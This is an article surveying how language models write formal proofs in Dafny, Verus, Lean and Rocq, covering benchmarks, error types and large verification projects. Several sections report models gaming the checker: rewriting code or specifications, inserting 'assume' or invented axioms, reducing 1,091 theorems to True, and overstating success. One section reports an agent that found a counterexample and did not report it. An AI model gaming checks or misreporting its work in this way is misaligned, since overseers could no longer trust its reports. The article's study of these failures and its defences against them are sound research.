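These tests all make it hard to separate knowledge of a library from skill at writing small steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) separate them in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* by using bare logic. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks. Subject knowledge doesn't help a model because the letters in the formulas have no particular meaning. The rules fit in a short prompt, so there are no lemma names to remember.

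The barest task allows only three patterns of axiom and one rule of inference, which is to conclude B from A and "A implies B". Proofs in such a system are very indirect. Two axiom patterns common in textbook systems of this kind are

K: A → (B → A)

S: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

With these, even "A implies A" takes five lines:

```
1. (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A))    S, with A → A for B and A for C
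2. A → ((A → A) → A)                                  K, with A → A for B
3. (A → (A → A)) → (A → A)                            from 2 and 1
4. A → (A → A)                                        K, with A for B
5. A → A                                              from 4 and 3
```

Every step is easy to check, but the first line is hard to think of because nothing in the goal suggests it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They report that tasks that require writing proofs at this low level remain far from solved.

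This has limited importance for practical verification, because Dafny's solver and Lean's automatic tactics prove "A implies A" immediately, so nobody needs a model to write those five lines. The task measures how well models write proofs without any such automation, and the poor results suggest that some of their success on other tasks depends on it.

Other ProofGrid tasks allow larger steps. A line states a formula and lists the earlier lines it follows from, much like Mizar's `by`, and a checker decides whether the step is valid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou estimate that the share of lines with a logical error in a model's proofs ranges from 0.9% for GPT-5.2 to 4.0% for GPT-5. If errors were independent, a proof of 72 lines, about the median length in their proof-checking task, would have no errors 51% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 5% of the time for GPT-5.

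Many of these errors are slips, which a model often recognises as wrong when shown the same inference separately. Long proofs therefore fail mostly because of a few wrong lines among many correct ones. A system can recover much of the work by checking each line as the model writes it, or by keeping the correct parts, as Cobblestone does.

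## How generated proof steps go wrong

Most bad proof steps waste only time and computing power, because the checker reports an error and the model tries again. Sometimes, though, the checker accepts an answer that doesn't prove what the user wanted. These mistakes are worse because there is no error message to reveal them.

### True steps in the wrong place

An assertion in Dafny helps prove only what comes after it. One of the eight hints from Banerjee and colleagues is to write `assert arr[..i+1] == arr[..i] + [arr[i]];` inside a loop that adds up an array. The assertion belongs before `i := i + 1;`. If it comes after, `i` is already the next position, so the assertion is about an element that the loop hasn't reached. On the last pass that element doesn't exist, and Dafny reports an index out of range. Models often choose the wrong position, which is why Laurel and dafny-annotator use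 a program to choose it.

A misplaced step can also pass verification but make the solver do much more work. *What is brittleness?* (2023), a post on the Dafny language's website, proves by induction that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n+1)/2. The proof uses two facts, one for n = 0 and one for larger n. If it states both at the top, the solver needs over a million resource units, a measure of its work. If it states each fact only in the branch that needs it, the solver needs about 100,000. Each extra fact in scope is one more thing the solver may try at each point.

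### One invariant too many

Banerjee and colleagues give an example in which a model wrote enough for a proof and then spoiled it with one more line. The method finds the largest of the first `x` numbers in an array, `best`, and scans the others for a larger one. It returns the position of the first larger number, or the last position if there is none. This is a shortened version of the scan, with some variables renamed:

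```
pos := 0;
while k < a.Length
  invariant x <= k <= a.Length
  invariant forall j :: x <= j < k ==> a[j] <= best
  invariant k == a.Length ==> pos == a.Length - 1
{
  if best < a[k] { pos := k; return; }
  k := k + 1;
}
pos := a.Length - 1;
```

The third invariant requires `pos` to be the last position once the scan has reached the end. In the array 3, 5, 4, 2 with `x` = 2, neither 4 nor 2 is larger than 5, so `k` reaches 4 while `pos` is still 0. The method sets `pos` to 3 only after the loop, so the invariant is false, and Dafny rejects the method even though the other invariants are enough to prove it correct.

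DafnyPro handles this by pruning. It deletes every invariant that Dafny can't confirm, runs Dafny again, and repeats this until the method verifies or the postcondition no longer follows. If pruning fails, DafnyPro restores the deleted invariants before the model's next attempt, because one of them may have been necessary but badly stated. Pruning added about 3 points on DafnyBench without any extra model calls.

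### Invented lemmas and unprovable goals

A model with imperfect recall of a library will call lemmas that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues found that this caused many of Gemini's failures in Lean. The checker catches a wrong name at once, so the remedy is to let the model look names up. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes Verus proofs with four search tools, which find lemmas by meaning, by module, inside macros, and among the results of earlier runs.

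Unprovable goals waste more effort, because the error message doesn't show whether a claim is false or its proof only lacks a step. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) includes a loop that visits the land cells of a grid. Its termination annotation is the size of the grid minus the number of land cells visited so far. Dafny reports that this number might not decrease and might fall below 0. A reader can see that the loop can't visit more cells than the grid has, but Dafny needs an invariant that states this. If the claim were false, Dafny would report much the same errors, and no annotation would help.

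Sun and colleagues had their agent try to prove eleven lemmas that an earlier run had made up. Ten were false, and after 34 rounds the agent had proved none of the eleven, not even the true one. A fresh session then restated all eleven properties correctly and proved them in four rounds.

Prometheus uses a second model to judge which claims are provable, but that model can be wrong. A counterexample proves that a claim is false, and Sun and colleagues' system declares a goal false only if the verifier has confirmed one. *ExVerus* (2026), which uses counterexamples to repair Verus proofs, solved 101 tasks that an earlier system, AutoVerus, could not, while AutoVerus solved 26 that ExVerus could not.

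*Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) uses Dafny to prove that programs are wrong. Suppose a function should add 1 to each number in a list and return the average, but a faulty version adds 1 only once, to the total. For the list 0, 0 it returns 1/2 instead of 1. The system restricts the input to that list and proves that the result breaks the specification. It refuted 47 of 103 faulty Python programs. It also refuted six of 103 correct ones, using inputs that their written descriptions hadn't excluded, such as a negative modulus.

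### Repair that stalls

*ATLAS* (2025) reports a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that reached 56.9% on DafnyBench by the fifth attempt and hardly improved after that. Claude 3 Opus gained 14 points over ten attempts, so the small model seems to have learned less from its errors. Larger systems also stall. In one run by Sun and colleagues, the typical proof obligation took 1.1 minutes, but the agent spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of the last ones and made little progress.

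Sun and colleagues attribute some of these failures to long sessions, in which the agent keeps rereading its growing history and its work gets worse. Their system starts a new session when progress stops and keeps the files. AxDafny relies on notes from earlier sessions to avoid repeating mistakes, but Sun and colleagues found that outdated notes could make a fresh agent give up too early. Splitting their hardest goal into smaller lemmas helped, but giving the solver a larger budget didn't.

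### Changing the program or the question

A model can also get past the checker by altering what the checker sees. In the example from Banerjee and colleagues, the original program contains this loop, shown here with the invariant that the model wrote:

```
b := a + 1;
while b < n
  invariant a <= b <= n
```

If `a` equals `n` at the start, `b` starts at `n+1` and the invariant is false. The correct invariant allows `b` to be `n+1` only in that case. The model instead changed the first line to `b := a`. The invariant now holds at the start, but the loop scans from one element earlier, so the proof is about a different program.

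The model can also make the specification easier to satisfy, either by weakening a postcondition so that it guarantees less or by strengthening a precondition so that it excludes difficult inputs. Or it can leave the specification unchanged and switch off checking with a command such as `assume false`, which makes the solver accept a contradiction. Loughridge and colleagues show a genuine solution beside one containing this line, and Dafny reports "3 verified, 0 errors" for both.

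A model can skip quite ordinary steps this way. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a Verus program that checks whether every number in a list is below a limit. The loop returns `false` at the first number that isn't. The proof needs one invariant, that all the numbers checked so far are below the limit. The model instead wrote an `assume` after the loop, stating that all the numbers are below the limit.

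### Invented axioms

The largest documented case is Sun and colleagues' first attempt at a cryptographic library, in which they replaced 1,178 proofs with placeholders for the agent to fill in. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the library's proof obligations, but a manual audit found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented and that five others broke proofs in neighbouring modules.

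An axiom is a statement that the verifier accepts without proof. The flaw in every invented axiom was that it described an output without specifying how that output came from the inputs. The most extreme one had no conditions and stated that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Calling it would make the verifier accept the compression code as correct, whatever the code did.

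The five broken modules show why checking one proof at a time isn't enough. When Verus checks a lemma that calls another lemma, it relies only on the other lemma's statement. Two lemmas that depend on each other can therefore verify separately, even though the argument is circular. Sun and colleagues later split a file of 23 lemmas among four parallel agents, which proved 11 of them. When the researchers joined the pieces, the lemmas formed such a circle, and Verus rejected the file. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* likewise requires the whole program to verify in one run under Dafny's normal settings.

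### Comparing before and after

Comparing the model's answer with its input catches most of these failures. DafnyPro strips the annotations from both and compares the remaining code, which catches `b := a`. This check also lets the model rewrite the whole file, which is easier than listing where each annotation should go.

Specifications also need to be compared with the originals. AxDafny requires every original precondition and postcondition to appear in the answer but allows new ones, so that the model can add helper lemmas. On its own, this rule would accept an extra precondition on the main method, such as `requires n == 0`, which excludes almost every input. Bakšys and colleagues prevent this by requiring the preconditions to match exactly. They allow extra postconditions, which only make the claim stronger.

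Breen and colleagues search the text of each AxDafny answer for commands that bypass the verifier: `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}` and `{:extern}`, which marks code that Dafny assumes is correct. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* compares such commands before and after the model edits the code, since the original author may have used some deliberately.

AxDafny has a second model review each answer because fixed rules miss some tricks. Its fixed checks, as Breen and colleagues describe them, don't compare the executable code, so only the second model could catch a change like `b := a`. A program that compares the code would be more reliable.

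Telling the model not to cheat works less well than enforcing the rules automatically. In Sun and colleagues' first attempt, the prompt forbade changing the specification, adding axioms and breaking other modules, but a program enforced only the ban on changing the specification. That rule held for all 451 rounds, while the agent broke the other two. Their later system enforces all three automatically. It also blocks the agent from reading the original proofs in the project's version history, since a copied proof would be correct but would not show the agent's ability.

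These checks matter even more in training, where a model learns to repeat any loophole that is rewarded. Ma and colleagues score each answer by the share of proof obligations it meets, from 0 to 1, and add 2 if everything verifies honestly. They subtract 1 for changing the specification, which also rules out the bonus, and 3 for using an assumption in place of a proof. An honest half-finished proof can score 0.5, while a complete proof of an altered specification scores at most 0 and one that uses `assume` at most −2. Submitting nothing scores −1.5, which is still better than cheating with an assumption. They fix the list of obligations in advance so that a model can't raise its share by adding easy ones such as `invariant true`.

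### Scores from before the checks

Banerjee and colleagues found that the scripts enforcing DafnyBench's rules missed some cases, and they attribute part of the earlier scores to cheating. Bakšys and colleagues say that the scripts let through stronger preconditions, weaker postconditions and new axioms. Bursuc and colleagues kept the original criteria when they retested newer models, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, so their 89.2% score may also be somewhat inflated.

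None of them reports by how much. The damaged files in the benchmark shifted scores in the opposite direction, so we can't tell whether the old figures are too high or too low overall. Other benchmarks have the same mixture of faults. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an audit that lists 4,833 faults in five formal-proof benchmarks. Some, such as empty statements and loopholes, raise scores, while unprovable statements lower them.

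Lahiri's experiment shows how often an agent can produce false proofs when it works without restrictions. The agent had to prove Python programs correct by writing a Dafny version of each one, with Dafny's error messages for help. It produced proofs for 98% of the 103 correct programs but also for 98% of the 103 faulty ones, so a test on correct programs alone would have missed the problem. In 57% of the false proofs it had rewritten the code, in 35% it had restated the goal with invented helper functions, and in 8% it had openly assumed something.

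### A valid proof about the wrong program

Lahiri's main system tries to prevent this. Dafny can't read Python, so a model must translate the program, describe the library functions it calls, and work out from the documentation which inputs are legal. The system writes the library descriptions and input conditions before it is given the specification, so it can't tailor them to the goal. It labels every line of the translation with the Python line it came from, or marks it as new. It then freezes all of this, and the proof search may only add annotations and lemmas.

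The programs are small, with a median of seven lines. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced proofs for 72 of the 103 correct programs and five of the 103 faulty ones. Weaker models did much worse.

| Model | Correct programs proved | Faulty programs "proved" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 of 103 | 5 of 103 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56 of 103 | 38 of 103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 of 103 | 12 of 103 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 103 | 2 of 103 |

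Dafny made no mistake in GPT-5.6 Sol's five false proofs. Each is a valid proof about a Dafny program that differs from the Python one, or about a narrower set of inputs:

- One faulty program goes wrong on text with extra spaces. The system had inferred a precondition that ruled out extra spaces.
- Two go wrong on fractional numbers. The translation gave their input the type "list of integers".
- One should return the largest number in a list but returns that number plus 1. The system had to write its own Dafny version of Python's `max`, and copied the faulty program's loop, including the extra 1. The program and the specification were then wrong in the same way, so they agreed.
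- One goes wrong only on negative numbers, which its description excludes. The proof was right and the benchmark's label was wrong.

Four of the 77 proofs were misleading. That share depends on the proportion of programs that are correct. If nine in ten programs were correct, instead of half, and the proof rates for correct and incorrect programs stayed the same, more than 99% of the proofs would concern correct programs.

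A proof can also be valid but prove nothing useful, because anything follows from assumptions that contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions used in optics. The theorem had passed a faithfulness check that translated it back into English, but two of its assumptions could not both be true. To catch such cases, the paper replaces a theorem's conclusion with a made-up statement about which nothing is known. If the same proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other.

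Finally, a proof covers only the properties in the specification. Breen and colleagues ran 75 verified solutions to their easier competition problems through the original tests, and only 32 passed. Of the others, 39 were too slow and four used too much memory. None failed because of a wrong answer, but the specifications included no requirements for speed.

### Proofs that stop working

Even a sound proof can later fail to verify. An SMT solver searches for a proof by choosing among many possible steps, and its choices can depend on the order of the formulas or the names in them. If the search is already long, a trivial change can make it run out of time. Dafny's developers call this brittleness.

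A Dafny post describes a function that adds two fractions. The first version verifies with Dafny 3.13.1 but not with Dafny 4. Even in 3.13.1, adding the line `var r1 := x + y;` breaks the proof, although nothing uses `r1`. A second version, with two intermediate assertions, verifies with Dafny 4.3.0. But it failed two of five runs of `dafny measure-complexity`, a command that reruns a proof with renamed variables, reordered definitions and new random seeds. A third version moves each step into its own lemma, so that the solver sees only the facts that step needs. It passed all five runs and verified in every Dafny release tested in the post.

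Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured solver instability on 60,000 reordered queries. The queries came from other kinds of software analysis and a solver competition, not from Dafny. They call a query unstable if its running times vary by at least as much as their average, or if only some of its reordered versions finish in time. The share of unstable queries ranged from 0% to 29%, depending on the solver and the source of the queries, and slower queries tended to vary more.

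Solvers cause some of the failures. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) tested 55 queries, mostly from Dafny projects, from a collection known to be unstable. Changing how the solver Z3 tracks its use of general rules cut the number of queries with varying outcomes by 85%. Stability also depends on the verifier. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) found all 363 queries from a key-value store verified in Verus to be stable, and describes Verus programs as generally more stable than those of similar tools.

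### Generated and human proofs compared

These measurements don't show whether a model's proofs break more easily than a person's. Mandiga and Li (2026) tested this in Lean in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* They rewrote small verified programs without changing what they compute, used Lean to confirm that the old and new versions agree, and ran the old proof on the new program. Every proof still worked when the only change was to store the result in a temporary variable before returning it. Other changes swapped the two sides of an operation such as addition, reversed a condition, or moved code into a helper function.

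The table shows the average share of changes that proofs from three specialised provers survived, compared with the benchmark's own proofs for the same programs.

| Prover | Programs | All changes: model, human | Code moved to a helper: model, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | 25 | 59%, 44% | 16%, 2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8 billion | 23 | 63%, 43% | 24%, 2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 21 | 62%, 44% | 26%, 2% |

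The generated proofs kept working more often than the human ones, but very few proofs of either kind still worked after code moved to a helper. Nearly all the human proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its definition. If the definition is `n % 10` and someone moves that expression into a helper, this replacement produces a call to the helper instead of `n % 10`, and the proof's next step fails. Some generated proofs began with a statement that the function equals `n % 10`, or the equivalent for their program, which Lean confirmed by computation. Those proofs still worked after the move, but they broke when the expression itself changed.

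The human proofs were easier to fix. Mandiga and Li tried adding the helper's name to one line for 54 of the failures among the human proofs, and this repaired 51. The same edit repaired 58 of 85 failures among the generated proofs. The programs were short and had no recursion. The human proofs were written only to show that the benchmark's tasks were solvable, and people who expect to maintain a proof for years might write it differently.

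For program verifiers, the evidence that generated proofs are fragile is indirect. Sun and colleagues compared a person's proofs of the cryptographic library with an agent's proofs of the same specifications. The agent's proofs were 16% shorter, but they called the solver's heuristic search for multiplication problems 409 times, compared with 92 in the person's. In one file, the person had split a long multiplication into many small steps, so a failure would show which step broke. The agent left larger problems to the solver. They expect such proofs to be more fragile, which fits Dafny's advice, but they base this on reading the proofs, not on rerunning them with changes.

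Nobody seems to have measured whether generated annotations in Dafny or Verus are more brittle than human ones. The workflow in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* already records how much work the solver does on each generated step and restructures the steps that need a lot of it. Running `measure-complexity` on human and generated annotations for the same programs would be an easy way to compare the two.

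## Reports from large verification projects

The benchmark programs are mostly short, and people had already verified many of them. In 2026, experts in formal proof began describing much larger projects, in which AI agents wrote thousands and sometimes hundreds of thousands of lines of proof. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the F* team, dates the change to late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became available inside coding tools.

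### From a published algorithm to a verified program

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, three computer scientists at Eindhoven University of Technology, give the most systematic account in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*. They verified 37 published algorithms, most of them about graphs, with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 running in Claude Code. They started from descriptions in research papers, so the agent had to produce the specification and the program as well as the proof. Each algorithm goes through ten steps:

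1. The agent rewrites the published algorithm as pseudocode and lists anything ambiguous.
2. It writes the preconditions and postconditions.
3. It uses a tool to generate a Python version and a Dafny version.
4. It tests the Python version on random inputs.
5. It writes the loop invariants and termination arguments.
6. It tests the invariants in Python and plans the lemmas.
7. It writes a full draft of the proof without running Dafny.
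8. Subagents, which are separate sessions that each work on one problem, get Dafny to accept every proof obligation individually.
9. Subagents keep working until Dafny verifies the whole file, and the agent checks the file for hidden assumptions.
10. The agent saves the transcripts for later use.

After step 2, a person reviews the pseudocode and the specification, and a tool locks both. The lock also covers the library definitions that the specification uses, because weakening a definition would weaken the specification without changing its text. The agent then does most of the proving, while the person watches and changes the strategy when the agent gets stuck.

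Step 6 can expose a bad invariant before anyone tries to prove it. For example, if a loop keeps swapping `x` and `y`, which both start at 5, the invariant `x == 5` is always true and passes an ordinary test, but Dafny can't prove it without `y == 5`. The workflow's checker finds the problem by also running the loop from altered states that still satisfy the invariant. If it changes `y` to 7, `x` is 7 after one pass, which breaks the invariant. The checker also leaves out one condition at a time to see which ones the proof seems to need.

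### Thirty-seven proofs and one unfinished one

The 37 proofs together contain more than 74,000 lines of Dafny and 2,300 lemmas. Edmonds' blossom algorithm finds the largest set of edges in a graph such that no two share a vertex. The Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm finds the dominators of every point in a network other than the starting point, meaning the points that every route from the start to that point must pass through. The Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test decides whether a graph stays connected when any two vertices are removed, and Wesselink and colleagues know of no earlier machine-checked proof of it.

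| Algorithm | Lines of Dafny | Lemmas | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected components | 274 | 7 | 55 |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 456 | 11 | 1 |
| Borůvka's spanning tree | 3,008 | 82 | 108 |
| Edmonds' blossom | 3,285 | 82 | 1 |
| Lengauer–Tarjan dominators | 3,812 | 126 | 1 |
| Biconnected components | 6,039 | 134 | 123 |
| Triconnectivity test | 9,731 | 370 | 14 |

The last column gives the number of days between the first saved version of the pseudocode and the first proof that passed, including days when nobody worked on the algorithm. Nineteen of the 37 proofs took one day. The shortest proof took 55 days, so the column is a poor measure of difficulty. Several early proofs stalled for weeks, and progress resumed only after the researchers built tools to show where the solver was doing the most work.

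For Edmonds' algorithm, humans only chose the problem and monitored progress. The agent wrote the specification, the invariants and the proof, which came to more than 1,100 obligations. But it could draw on a detailed Isabelle proof of the same algorithm, so it didn't have to find the main ideas.

The unfinished proof is for a Hopcroft–Tarjan algorithm that splits a graph into its triconnected components and is related to the triconnectivity test. The proof had reached 16,658 lines and 460 lemmas. At one point the agent kept proposing intermediate claims without getting closer to a proof. After some discussion, it made a graph of the dependencies between claims and started with the claims that didn't depend on others, with much better results. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had needed a similar record.

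### When every obligation passes but the program fails

Steps 8 and 9 are separate because Dafny can verify each assertion in a program individually and still fail to verify the whole program. By default, Dafny puts several assertions from one method or lemma into the same query to the solver. The solver applies its general rules to the expressions in the query, so a rule about pairs of vertices has 9 instances if the query mentions three vertices and 400 if it mentions 20. The solver may then run out of time working through facts irrelevant to its goal.

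Dafny can check each assertion in a method separately. For one method in the Bron–Kerbosch graph algorithm, this cut the solver's work from 113.2 million resource units to 5.2 million. Wesselink and colleagues used this technique more often than any other they have documented so far. It can also increase the solver's work, because the solver repeats steps that the assertions would have shared. Verification of the main method of Borůvka's algorithm ran out of memory this way, and hiding part of the context fixed the problem.

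Hiding facts from the solver was the most effective technique overall, and it succeeded in all 11 documented cases. In Dafny an author can make a definition opaque, which gives the solver its name but not its content. Wesselink and colleagues did this for a method's specification, its invariants and the specifications of everything it calls. When the proof needs a fact, the method calls a small lemma that reveals only the definitions relevant to that fact. In the proof of the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, hiding only some of the definitions still left 36 timeouts. Hiding all of them removed every timeout and cut the solver's work from 2.1 billion units to 144 million.

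Most of the routine steps in earlier sections supply a fact that the solver lacks, such as `a[..] == a[..a.Length]`. In these large methods, the solver often has the facts it needs but also too many others. Tests that delete one assertion from a short program hardly measure this problem. Because of it, Wesselink and colleagues moved elementary facts about set sizes and arithmetic into separate lemmas. Such a fact can take as much solver effort to prove as a hard obligation when it is inside a large method, but almost none in its own lemma.

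Seven claims failed because they were false. The agent discovered this by testing them, after it had tried every way of reducing the solver's load without success.

### The work that experts hand over

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Code to verify one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler with proofs in Rocq. The stage names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y = g(x) in f(y)". Human experts had spent several months on the proof for a similar stage. The agent used that proof as a template and finished in about 96 hours. It set up inductions, split them into cases, applied existing lemmas and wrote new ones where needed.

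The agent struggled most with the part that Paraskevopoulou considered simplest. It copied the old proof and fixed the errors one by one over many slow rounds. Paraskevopoulou finally corrected two tactic calls by hand. Rocq normally shows its user the current goal and hypotheses after each step. The agent saw only the error messages from compiling the whole file, so it often got the names of hypotheses wrong.

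In a later post, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), Paraskevopoulou describes giving a model about 45 pages of handwritten proof about a language for specifying smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Over a weekend, the model turned them into 4,400 formal lines and found a small error. This is close to what Wang, Scazzariello and Chiesa proposed in 2025. However, it is one example, and the handwritten proof was unusually thorough.

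Experts seem most willing to delegate maintenance. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean proof that a new safety check for the smart contract language Move is sound. The check rejects programs in which a reference could point to data that no longer exists. One researcher working with Claude Code produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, a job the team thinks would normally take a person-year. The main proof has 41 cases, and each must re-establish 35 conditions. Adding lists to the language required changes to more than 30 files, which the agent made in a day because the same small change recurred throughout.

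In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) had an agent use Rocq to write a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Spiwack was most impressed that the agent often responded to an error by adding a missing lemma in a different file. Conventional automation reports the error and leaves the person to write the lemma. Spiwack had never noticed how tiring it was to switch files for something trivial. The agent was also good at producing counterexamples to claims it judged false.

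The largest project gave almost all of the work to agents. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many agents. The Rocq proofs already contained the argument, but the agents had to rebuild them because Lean has different tactics and libraries. When the expert stopped the automatic phase, 471 of the 4,908 proof obligations (about 10%) remained. Agents proved these in supervised sessions on one file at a time. Of the expert's 1,071 messages, 951 concerned the organisation of the work and only three suggested a technical solution.

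### The work they keep

*Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (Swamy, 2026) reports that agents wrote more than 100,000 lines of F* for about 50 textbook algorithms in roughly a month. Swamy, who helps develop F*, wrote none of it by hand and concluded that agents had "mastered the mechanics of low-level proof engineering", at least for proofs of this kind. The specifications were much worse. For Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, the first postcondition required only that the distance from the starting point to itself be at most 0. A later one required that no computed distance exceed the true one, which a program could satisfy by returning all zeros. Several rounds of review by other agents missed a pointless extra loop in another version.

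Swamy gave feedback on that one algorithm about a dozen times. People still had to audit about 5,000 lines of specification, a twentieth of the total.

The CompCert project had the same problem on a larger scale. The project compiled even though agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to `True`, which is trivial to prove. The first audit of the translated definitions found these statements. Checking and repairing the definitions took about 59% of the 83.5 billion tokens that the agents processed.

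In a subtler change, the agent removed the step count from a theorem. Paraskevopoulou caught this only during the proof of the final result. A compiler should not turn a program that runs forever into one that stops, and the usual way to prove this requires the compiled program to take at least as many steps as the original. Under CertiCoq's way of counting, applying one variable to another takes three steps before this stage and two after it, so the method fails. The agent found this counterexample but did not report the problem.

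Experts also still decide the strategy, especially where there is no earlier proof to follow. A Move value can take one of several forms, each with its own fields. The soundness proof depends on a lemma that overwriting a value with another of the same type leaves every path to a field inside it intact. The lemma fails if each value stores only the fields of its current form, and the representation the agent proposed didn't solve this. The researcher gave every value the fields of all its possible forms and filled the unused ones with defaults, so that the layout never changes. The agent did propose most of the 35 conditions in the main proof, and the researcher decided which to keep. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a similar division of work, in which Claude Code completes many complex steps but needs a person to manage the project.

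### What it costs

Spiwack found the SAT solver much quicker to build than a program and proof written by hand, but slower than writing the program alone. Part of the delay came from the main invariant, about 50 lines long, which Spiwack got wrong at first. The weekly token allowance usually ran out in under two days. By Spiwack's rough estimate, the proofs cost a hundred times as much to generate as the program. The proof file grew to more than 7,000 lines and Spiwack no longer understood it, which made it hard to tell why a proof was slow or how to help.

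Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, is more enthusiastic. The Lean project (2026) quotes Ho as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." This account may not conflict with Spiwack's. The SymCrypt team derives its specifications from published standards, according to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, whereas Spiwack had to invent one. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a similar process at the company Runtime Verification, where two commercial provers prove the obligations about cryptographic code. Both teams begin with the specification largely settled, and that is the part experts find hardest to delegate.

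### Long proofs and underused automation

Generated proofs are often long. Paraskevopoulou's has 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for the human proof of a similar stage, and CompCert grew from 149,000 lines in Rocq to 392,000 in Lean. Differences between the tasks and the languages explain some of the extra length. The mathematician Heather Macbeth suggests another reason in a talk.

In *Proofs and the tools they use*, Macbeth (2025) manually cleaned up Lean proofs of competition problems taken from AI papers. Much of one proof was irrelevant, and Macbeth concluded that the model "does not understand the full strength of the automation" it was using. This automation consisted of the tactics `linarith`, which proves an inequality by combining known ones, and `simp`, which simplifies expressions. A model that underestimates `linarith` will work out intermediate inequalities that the tactic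 would have found on its own. Macbeth saw the same fault in the other examples.

One problem concerns integers x and y with y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517. If y² were more than 517, the left side would be larger than the right, so y lies between −22 and 22. Macbeth's proof says this and lets Lean try all 45 values. Another problem is to show that

a²b(a−b) + b²c(b−c) + c²a(c−a) ≥ 0

when a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. Macbeth writes down a sum of three products that clearly can't be negative and has Lean check that the left side is half of it. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same kind of argument for a different triangle inequality in the Dafny tests by Bakšys and colleagues, so models can write in this style.

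Macbeth offers several reasons why they rarely did. The AI systems earned no reward for short proofs, some of the tactics were only a few years old, and people seldom write this way either. One tactic, `polyrith`, replaces itself with the result it finds, so it may never appear in the finished proofs that models learn from. The examples date from April 2025 or earlier, and Macbeth chose them to criticise them, but they fit Aryal's later finding that OpenAI's Lean library is full of intermediate claims that save nothing.

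### How far to trust the reports

Nobody did any of these projects both with and without a model. The CertiCoq proof took 96 hours, compared with months for the earlier proof, but the people who wrote the earlier one had to invent the method that the agent copied. Paraskevopoulou also kept no log of the human hours.

The people involved were unusually qualified. Swamy works on the language used, and Spiwack wrote a doctoral thesis on proofs about programs. They could tell when a specification was too weak or an agent was trying to prove something false, which a newcomer might miss. They also chose what to verify. Wesselink and colleagues point out that their algorithms are well known and had probably appeared in the models' training data.

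Failed projects are less likely to produce a report. Some failures might have gone unreported if a later attempt hadn't succeeded. Paraskevopoulou first asked the agent to finish an abandoned proof of about 1,200 lines, and the agent stalled. Swamy's group considered the textbook project in 2025 but dropped it because the models they were training on more than a million lines of F* weren't good enough. The project later succeeded with newer models.

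The projects and the benchmarks report broadly similar results when models fill in proof steps for a fixed statement. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) cites a benchmark of 849 proof tasks from eight real Verus projects, of which the best system solved over 80%. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent proved all 217 lemmas of a Rocq proof about the safety of Rust's standard libraries, with no human help. In the CompCert project, a similar share of the obligations, 90%, was done before the supervised phase. CompCert's final figure of 100% is not a success rate, because the expert kept the agents working until every obligation was done.

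The benchmarks give the model a finished specification and a small file, so they leave out the auditing and the overloaded solver that took much of the effort in these projects. Benchmark results are also more encouraging for small models, such as those that Banerjee and colleagues trained. The large projects that name their models used the strongest commercial ones available. Spiwack tried a cheaper model to save tokens and called the results disastrous.
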